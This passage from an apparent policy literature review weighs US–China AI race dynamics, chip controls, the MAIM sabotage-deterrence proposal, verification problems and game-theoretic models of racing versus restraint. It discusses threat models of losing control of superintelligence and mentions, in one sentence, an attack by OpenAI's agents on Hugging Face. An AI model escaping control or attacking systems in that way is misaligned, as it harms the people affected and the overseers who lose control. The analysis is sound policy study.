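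Chinese developers feel the chip shortage. According to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the problem was bans on chip shipments and had never been money. A vice-president at Tencent's cloud business made a similar complaint in 2025.

Chinese laboratories can get round the controls by remotely using chips in data centres outside China, which is why Amodei wants a crackdown on remote access. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes how they also get more out of the chips they have through better algorithms and engineering, which is harder to prevent. Rendall and colleagues expect such improvements eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Washington has also loosened the controls at times, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.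 So controls might lengthen the lead, but they can't make it permanent. They become more valuable if Brundage is right that AI companies can't yet stop a sophisticated state from stealing their models, because a state that steals a model still needs chips to adapt and run it.

The controls also make an agreement harder to reach. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", and that the technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiang has a point, because a lead gives bargaining strength only if the leader is willing to trade some of it, and Amodei's insistence on the chip controls rules out one of the most obvious concessions. Supporters of firm controls reply that allies have less reason to enforce them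 if they expect Washington to trade them away.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States might lose a race, and that by racing it could create the rival it fears. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States had constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Defenders of the lead can answer that a rival could overtake the United States without racing, just by steadily improving its products. That is a good reason to keep up, but it does little to justify skipping safety work to get further ahead.

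War becomes more likely the more states think they stand to gain from leading in AI. Racing states would automate more of their military decisions, perhaps even nuclear ones, and leave themselves less time to think in a crisis. They would also raise tension over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a government might risk nuclear war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think its chance to act was running out.

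A lead in AI may be worth less than it seems. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race could dominate the losers, partly because spies could soon erase its advantage. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that even a much richer and better-armed state couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. It would first have to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons in a strike it could never fully test, and the enemy could use decoys, act unpredictably and find other ways to deliver a bomb. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A state that fears being dominated could therefore attack a rival that is ahead, even if the rival's lead would never have brought dominance.

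If Fearon is right, a Chinese lead would be less dangerous too, and the United States would have less reason to risk losing control of AI to prevent one. This argument doesn't answer Amodei's worry about drones, because a country can lose a great deal in a war without being conquered. Bauschard agrees that America must keep up in such weapons, but he objects that Amodei never explains what the lead should be in, since drones also need minerals, factories and energy, which a better model doesn't supply by itself.

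Rendall and colleagues think loss of control could be far worse than the other dangers. Racing leaves less time for alignment research, draws money away from it and encourages secrecy. They quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that with the right choices they can make it very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also relies on a "race to the top", in which a company's safety practices attract good staff and competitors adopt the same practices to keep up. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz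 thinks the benefit doesn't justify the acceleration, because a company can set an example from second place and the leading companies' safety standards are still far too low.

Lifland would put the steps in a different order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have it resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible, and its value depends on whether China would also hold back. With a nine-month lead, the United States could pause for three months of talks to find out, and if they failed it would still be ahead, with six months left to spend on safety.

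## The case for deterrence or waiting instead of a treaty

A state that fears its rival's lead in AI has options besides racing and signing a treaty. It could threaten to disable any project that seemed likely to give the rival power over everyone else, or it could put off a treaty until governments know more about what to limit and how to check it. Supporters of deterrence mainly doubt that anyone could enforce a treaty at present, while people who would rather wait worry more about the harm a badly designed one would do.

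### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence alone puts its rivals' survival at risk. If it keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished, covertly at first and openly if that fails. A state that expects this has little reason to try to build superintelligence alone.

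Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think it is the default, because states already have the motive and the means to spy on and damage each other's AI projects. They call a moratorium without verification "toothless".

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could hit back after a nuclear attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to explain why the threat of retaliation wouldn't work for AI. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of striking. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize worth more than 102. If the enemy protects its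 weapons and the chance falls to one in ten, the prize must be worth more than 910. But in this model, a state that loses the race to advanced AI has no way to retaliate. It also suffers the full damage if the winner loses control, so holding back doesn't keep it safe. MAIM is meant to supply the missing threat by having rivals act before anyone has won.

The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is fairly likely to work. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 3.2 by advancing alone and 2.5 if both sides wait. Suppose successful sabotage leaves the state where it would be if both sides had waited, minus the cost of advancing, so that it gets 1.9. Compared with joint waiting, the state then gains 0.7 by advancing if the sabotage fails and loses 0.6 if it works, so the threat deters it only if the sabotage has more than about a 54% chance of working.

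Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND similarly object that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The state would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

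### What the threat depends on

Rivals can stop a project only if they can detect it. Frontier data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily, but what developers are doing inside them is much harder to detect. Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, partly because its progress came from better algorithms. A government could also mistake a harmless project for a threat. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might think it was rushing to build superintelligence and attack.

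Inspections would reduce both kinds of error, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds this reasoning circular. A state can't credibly threaten to act when its rival crosses a line unless it can already tell when that happens. It could threaten unrelated targets until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would have good reason to resist this blackmail.

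Sabotage may also only delay AI development. Developers can rebuild, move their work or go back to an earlier version of a model. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Delay still has some value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, favour deterrence partly because it would slow both sides, though they don't expect it to stop AI permanently. The extra time makes the world safer only if states use it for safety research or negotiation.

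States also need to know what would provoke an attack. The main example from Hendrycks and his co-authors is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this threshold comes very late, and that rivals would have no time to respond if progress after it were fast enough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. The threshold is also unclear, because automation increases gradually and a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify a war.

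Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though it is unclear how destructive an attack would have to be. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a laboratory could go from mostly automated to fully automated research without any outsider knowing.

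Limiting the conflict once sabotage begins may be the hardest part of deterrence. The United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that Chinese leaders might therefore accept some risk of American domination rather than attack an American AI project. Washington would then have little reason to believe a Chinese threat. Better security could make matters worse, because if developers could block cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten only military strikes. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia.

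Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM. They propose reducing them through talks to clarify red lines, responses that start mild and escalate, and inspections. They are right that a government might attack an AI project it feared even without a doctrine. But a public doctrine of preventive sabotage also gives each side a new reason to fear the other, and perhaps to strike first.

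China may not want to stop American progress. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies make the breakthroughs while it learns their secrets through espionage and then puts the technology to better use. It would then have little reason to sabotage those companies.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

MAIM assumes that a state without superintelligence could be helpless against one that had it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would prevent this, partly because no state could rely on a disarming first strike. To avoid retaliation, the state with superintelligence would otherwise need a nearly perfect defence, which he thinks would be even harder to achieve because missiles can change course at random.

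Fearon uses North Korea to show how little wealth and population matter against a nuclear-armed state. Its population is 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. American military superiority has not given Washington any noticeable ability to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win such a crisis if it cares more about what is at stake, as it probably would if its survival were in question.

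If Fearon is right, governments have less reason to race or to attack a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, but Fearon has the better argument about the first years after a breakthrough. A state would need time to manufacture any new weapon and train its forces to use it, and its rivals could use some of that time to respond.

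Fearon's argument covers conquest and coercion over vital interests, and he accepts that AI could upset the balance in other ways. Better targeting might help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. States that feared for their nuclear forces might build more weapons or adopt riskier procedures for using them. He worries most that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, and he hopes that the United States and China will cooperate to prevent this, as the superpowers did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten people. This is a large gap, because a nuclear arsenal can deter a government from invading but can't stop it from accidentally losing control of its own AI. Even if Fearon is right, rivals who feared such a loss of control would still have a reason to interfere.

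### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. In his view, peace lasted because each side could survive an attack and retaliate, so striking first was futile. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that Washington keep up in AI, watch its rivals closely and make its data centres and other infrastructure much harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict.

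This is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. They warn against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because rivals fear a project that nobody can stop. The disagreement depends on how suddenly AI could change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so one state couldn't dominate the rest all at once. If he is right, his plan is safer. If automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, a well-protected project would terrify rivals, and promises not to attack it probably wouldn't last.

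### Reasons to wait

Gradual progress would also give governments more time to decide what a treaty should cover. Compute is the easiest thing to limit now, but DeepSeek made R1 with much less infrastructure than American companies used for their best models, and Mazarr expects superintelligence to require new kinds of training beyond those behind today's language models. Limits based on what a system can do have problems too because, as MIRI points out, developers can't reliably predict a new model's abilities and can extend them considerably after training. This poor visibility, which also makes deterrence risky, makes a treaty hard to write.

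The difficulty of verifying a treaty is another reason to wait. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI are so closely mixed, and often so alike, that inspectors would have to look into a state's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards that would make military AI recognisable. Hendrycks and Khoja describe research on checking where chips are, and on using AI to help inspect data centres, as promising but at an early stage. If governments signed a treaty before these methods were ready, they might have to choose between trusting a rival and accusing it without good evidence.

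A treaty could also delay the benefits of AI. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He opposes a general halt but still wants governments to coordinate in other ways.

Some opponents reject a treaty outright rather than waiting for a better one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect that China would cheat while American law forced American companies to comply. They write that "proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible". They want Washington to restrict its adversaries' access to the technology and to move "as quickly as possible" itself. In their view, China would join only if it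 expected an advantage over the United States. But rivals can also want an agreement that helps both of them, for example by lowering the chance of a disaster that would hit both countries. Their warning about cheating is a stronger objection, particularly to a treaty with weak inspections.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks people worry far too much about regulating AI badly. She thinks the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little, and expects most mistakes only to slow AI down. She also doubts that a halt would last far too long, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits. Her comparison is persuasive if the danger is large and a treaty would reduce it. But a treaty that only one side obeyed might give up AI's benefits and leave most of the danger.

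Waiting is risky because the chance to agree may not come back. A state far ahead may see no reason to bargain, growing profits may make restraint harder to accept, and the technology may be hard to control by the time governments understand it well. If AI research becomes fully automated, governments may have only months to negotiate. Smaller shocks, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, could persuade them to act sooner, but they can't count on a warning that is alarming enough to make them act but still survivable. The case for waiting is stronger for permanent commitments, which deserve long reflection, than for temporary limits that states can revise.

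### Using threats to support an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last. They hope it will hold off a dangerous bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a more stable system with better verification. They call its transparency measures and graduated responses "scaffolding" for agreements that states could enforce. Inspections under a treaty would make deterrence less likely to go wrong, and the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to comply with the treaty. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust.

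MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute in data centres. Rivals can see these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But deterrence would then stop anyone from developing advanced AI at all and would delay some of its benefits, much as a treaty to halt it would. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed combining the two approaches in an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

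Even states that refuse a treaty need some contact for deterrence to work. The hotline that the United States and China agreed to in 2026 might let China explain a large purchase of chips before the United States reacted. Inspections are more awkward, because a state that declares its data centres also shows its rival where to strike. That state might reasonably ask for a promise that nobody will attack sites that follow the rules.

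A state that cheats and wins may become too powerful to punish, and neither threats nor inspections solve this problem. David Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that states publicly agree now that anyone who breaks an agreement should lose more than they gained by breaking it. He hopes that a future superintelligence that roughly shared human values would treat this as guidance on how to deal with those who cheated to build it. The cheaters would presumably try to build a system that took their side, but they couldn't be certain of succeeding.

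## What kind of game the rival states are playing

How much states need threats and inspections depends on whether they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which only enforcement can make an agreement last, or a trust dilemma, in which good evidence of the rival's restraint may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the value of advancing alone (T) is higher than the value of joint restraint (C), while in a trust dilemma it is lower.

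### The argument for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that two assumptions held by people who want to race to superintelligence together make a race self-defeating. The first is that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions, and a race makes sense only if both are true.

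Such a project would invite attack, and if it succeeded, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. Losing control of the AI would be a worse disaster, because a system that could defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it. It would also be more likely, because a project could gain such an advantage only if its AI improved too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene, and that would leave little time to work out how to control the system.

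This shows that a race is worse than joint restraint, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a lone advance must be worse than joint restraint too. The dangers apply to a lone project, but whether they outweigh the prize depends on how much the state wants the prize, and the assumption about survival largely decides that in advance. A government that only wants to be safe gains little by dominating a rival that has agreed to stop, but one that wants power for its own sake, or expects enormous wealth, might gain a lot. The argument therefore works well against people who want to race for defensive reasons, but it doesn't show that real governments have only defensive reasons.

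### The probability at which the game changes

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), contains a simple model of how likely a catastrophe must be before the game changes. Let joint restraint be worth 0. Winning with a system that stays under control is worth W, and losing to a rival who keeps control costs W. A catastrophe costs both sides D, and q is the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first loses control of it. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss cancel out. The four values are then:

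- C = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- R = −qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD

Advancing alone becomes worse than joint restraint when qD is larger than (1 − q)W, or equivalently when q is above W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold for q is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

| Chance of catastrophe | C | T | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
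| 10% | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.8 | Tipping point |
| 20% | 0 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Trust dilemma |

The post is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but with advanced AI, Ash wrote, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action". Ash concluded that states can't escape the race unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. In the model, the tipping point is that high only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the tipping point is 1%. Nobody can measure this ratio, and it may differ between a country and its leader. One reader of the post pointed out that a leader might hope superintelligence would let them live far longer, which would make winning worth much more to them.

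Passing the tipping point isn't enough to make restraint realistic. With these payoffs, a state does better to wait only if it thinks its rival will wait with a probability above (1 − q)W/(qD). That threshold is 81% when q is 12%, just past the tipping point. It falls to 44% when q is 20%, and to 11% when q is 50%.

Fear of losing makes joint restraint harder. It doesn't move the tipping point, because neither T nor C involves losing. But suppose a government thinks defeat would be as bad as a catastrophe, as Washington does in Katzke and Futerman's example. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, it would need to be 80% confident that its rival would hold back, instead of 44%. Two governments could both prefer joint restraint and still be unable to reach that level of confidence.

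States might also agree on a careful pace instead of a halt. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. A careful country facing one that rushes has a chance x of being first, and if either rushes, both lose c because of the added danger. Rushing alone is worse than joint caution when c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 30%, the threshold is 1.6. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 50, c passes that threshold once rushing adds more than a 3.2% chance of one.

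The threshold is low because a country that rushes alone only raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, while one that breaks a ban could win a prize nobody else was seeking. An agreement on pace may therefore be less tempting to break than a ban. But Abraham and colleagues make the generous assumption that careful development adds no risk of catastrophe.

They also let the two countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to rush forever if the other rushes once. The threat works best while AGI is probably many rounds away, because there is more future cooperation to lose. Restraint also depends on how much each country earns at each pace in the meantime. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that repeated play made the rivalry worse in his model, which begins as a prisoner's dilemma and ends in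 mutual sabotage. He then added the accumulating risks of misuse and loss of control, which could make cooperation possible.

### Why a bigger catastrophe may not stop a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter states at all. He assumes the rival is already racing. Since dropping out wouldn't protect a state if the rival lost control, only the chance of winning affects its choice. Tan's "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which states deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected loss rises but states keep racing.

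The LessWrong model gives the same result if the rival is racing. When q is 20%, joining the race is better than waiting by 0.8, however large D is. Tan compares R with S, whereas Katzke and Futerman's case depends on comparing T with C, so both can be right. Fear of catastrophe can keep two states from starting a race, but it may not end a race already under way. This is a strong reason to seek assurances early, and it explains why Tan expects smaller AI disasters to do little to slow the race.

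Tan proposes to make developers pay for the damage they risk and to share the prize. No court could make a superpower pay, so liability would work mainly inside countries, and sharing looks more useful between them. If sharing halved both the gain from winning and the loss from defeat, the tipping point in the earlier example would fall from 10% to about 5%. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the confidence a state needs would fall from 44% to 22%. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one such bargain, in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

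Tan's result depends on the second racer adding nothing to the danger. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% when the rival races alone and 30% when both race, waiting is worth −2.6 and joining −2.7. The state then does better to wait whatever its rival does, and it doesn't need an agreement. The 30% figure is plausible, since two projects that each carried an independent 20% risk would have a combined risk of 36%. But a government that thought defeat was as bad as catastrophe would still join.

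### When the two sides see the risk differently

Each government acts on its own estimate of the danger. Suppose the values in the table hold, and Washington puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% while Beijing puts it at 5%. Beijing then does better by advancing, whatever Washington does. Washington would prefer joint restraint, but if it knows Beijing's estimate, it advances too. Both governments also advance if each puts the chance at 20% but thinks the other puts it at 5%.

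For this reason, Abraham and colleagues stress that the two countries must agree on the risk and know that they agree. Trump's remark that the dangers are things that "won't happen" gives Beijing little reason to think Washington is past the tipping point. Xi has mentioned loss of control in a speech, according to the LessWrong post, but it is hard to tell how much this concern influences Chinese policy. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as costly. They cite a 2023 letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause, and polls in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Such opinions could eventually influence governments, but they are poor evidence of what the two leaders believe now.

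The leader and the follower can also face different incentives. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and they vary the harm the catastrophe would do, the gap between the states, the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. If the harm is great enough, both states pause. If it is small, and especially if the states are nearly level, both race. In between, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A leader that spends part of its lead on safety could therefore tempt the follower to race. Pausing makes sense under more conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller or when the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible.

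The security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps alarm the other, makes it hard to correct mistaken fears. AI is particularly prone to it, because the same data centre can serve customers or train a military system. If China responds to American chip controls with more secrecy and a larger domestic chip programme, Washington may take this as proof that China is racing.

### How competition lowers safety

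States that decide to race still have to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

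Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), which equals se, so the team gains seε/μ. But disaster also becomes more likely in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/2. The team stops cutting safety when these are equal:

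se/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)

Safety can't go above 1, so if μ is at least 2e, both teams are fully careful. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(2e).

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk, because they are likely to lose if they are careful.

If both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them, Δ, determines how safe the winner is. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower gives up if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at full safety if the gap is large enough. When the gap is narrow, the leader still wins but has to accept a high risk of disaster to do so.

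When μ is 1.5, dropping every precaution can make up for two-thirds of the largest possible gap in capability. Their formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

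Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every row. But adding teams doesn't raise the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

Lower enmity makes every two-team case safer. Enmity depends on how each side expects the winner to behave, so a believable promise not to use superintelligence to subjugate the loser would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. Such a promise is hard to believe from a government that talks about lasting military dominance.

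Ignorance is safest in this model, but states can't choose it, since they already know a good deal about themselves. In practice, they choose whether to reveal their progress to each other. The last two rows differ only slightly, and which is higher depends on the level of enmity.

### Luck, openness and how decisive a lead is

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Real research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model through a number m, called decisiveness. If two states' scores differ by d, the one ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. When m is low, a small lead barely helps. When m is very high, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

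If two equally capable states are both fully careful, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster, each has an expected value of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.8, it gains a lead of 0.2. With m at 1, that raises its chance of winning only to 55%, and its expected value falls to 0.8 × 0.55, or 0.44. With m at 20, its chance of winning rises to 98% and its expected value to 0.79. So careful states stay careful when luck mostly decides the race, but cut safety when a small lead decides it.

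Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities helps. States that learn they are far apart can take fewer risks, but states that learn they are close have a reason to take more. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

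For AI, this means openness is safer if progress is gradual and followers can recover, but more dangerous if a lead of a few months could start an unstoppable intelligence explosion. It also supports sharing progress early, because decisiveness probably rises as states become surer of what works. That happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. Once the American government could forecast how long the work would take, it spent heavily, kept its results secret and carried out the first test despite Edward Teller's worries about igniting the atmosphere.

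Emery-Xu and colleagues offer other historical cases. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it led Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. The cases fit the model, but they are weak tests of it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations and they mostly show states speeding up, not accidents becoming more likely.

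The effect of the gap also depends on hostility. A wider gap makes a race more dangerous when hostility is high and less dangerous when it is low, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of earlier work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a later version of that work, found that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A large American lead might therefore make China more careful or more desperate, depending on what it expects from an American victory.

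Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's experiments can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Both states then become less careful, because a state's precautions slow only that state but protect both. Two national projects that each run risky tests fit this model better than one in which only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

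If China is determined to build superintelligence whatever the United States does, assurances from Washington can't prevent a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is so determined. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and in public China doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They compare the American technology industry to past groups that had inside information, stood to gain from competition and exaggerated foreign threats. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that many prominent promoters of the idea of a race benefit from it through investment and looser regulation. A financial motive is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false.

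Abraham and colleagues suggest that the United States may be focusing on frontier models while China focuses on spreading AI through its economy. Those aims are compatible with a trust dilemma, or with no race to superintelligence at all. A government that mainly wants more productive factories and hospitals can get much of that from existing systems and from copying later ones.

Other evidence points towards a race. The goal in Alibaba's roadmap is superintelligence, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists a trillion-yuan investment announced by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that China told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. That warning suggests more concern about secrets than Rendall and colleagues allow for. According to *Against racing to AGI*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues also predicts a race between the two countries.

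China has also resisted limits. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, its representative Wu Zhaohui insisted on every country's equal right to develop and use AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) interprets China's position paper on AI governance as a warning against any framework that might contain China's progress. This resistance could mean that China wants to race, but a country that is behind would also object to a limit that preserved its rival's lead, even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

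On balance, the public evidence suggests that China cares most about using AI across its economy. None of the contrary evidence shows a state programme to build superintelligence first. Alibaba is a company with products to sell, and a trillion yuan can pay for ordinary industrial AI. But a secret programme would leave few public traces, and China's shortage of advanced chips makes its intentions hard to judge. China may be concentrating on applications because it prefers them or because it can't yet compete at the frontier.

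Since China could also reach superintelligence without racing, evidence that it isn't racing doesn't show that it would stop if the United States did.

American intentions are easier to infer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an Axios account of private conversations with senior Biden officials, who worried about lost jobs and misinformation but judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning. The Trump administration says openly that it wants to win. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington would press ahead regardless of what Beijing did, even if many American officials see themselves as only responding to China.

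### How to tell the games apart

Both games can end in a race, so racing alone doesn't show which one the states are playing. The most useful evidence is what a government does once it has good reason to believe that its rival has slowed down. In a trust dilemma it slows down too, while in a prisoner's dilemma it keeps going to gain an advantage. An American pause of the kind Lifland proposes could test China this way, but only if China can verify it. Otherwise, China might keep going only because it doesn't believe the pause is real.

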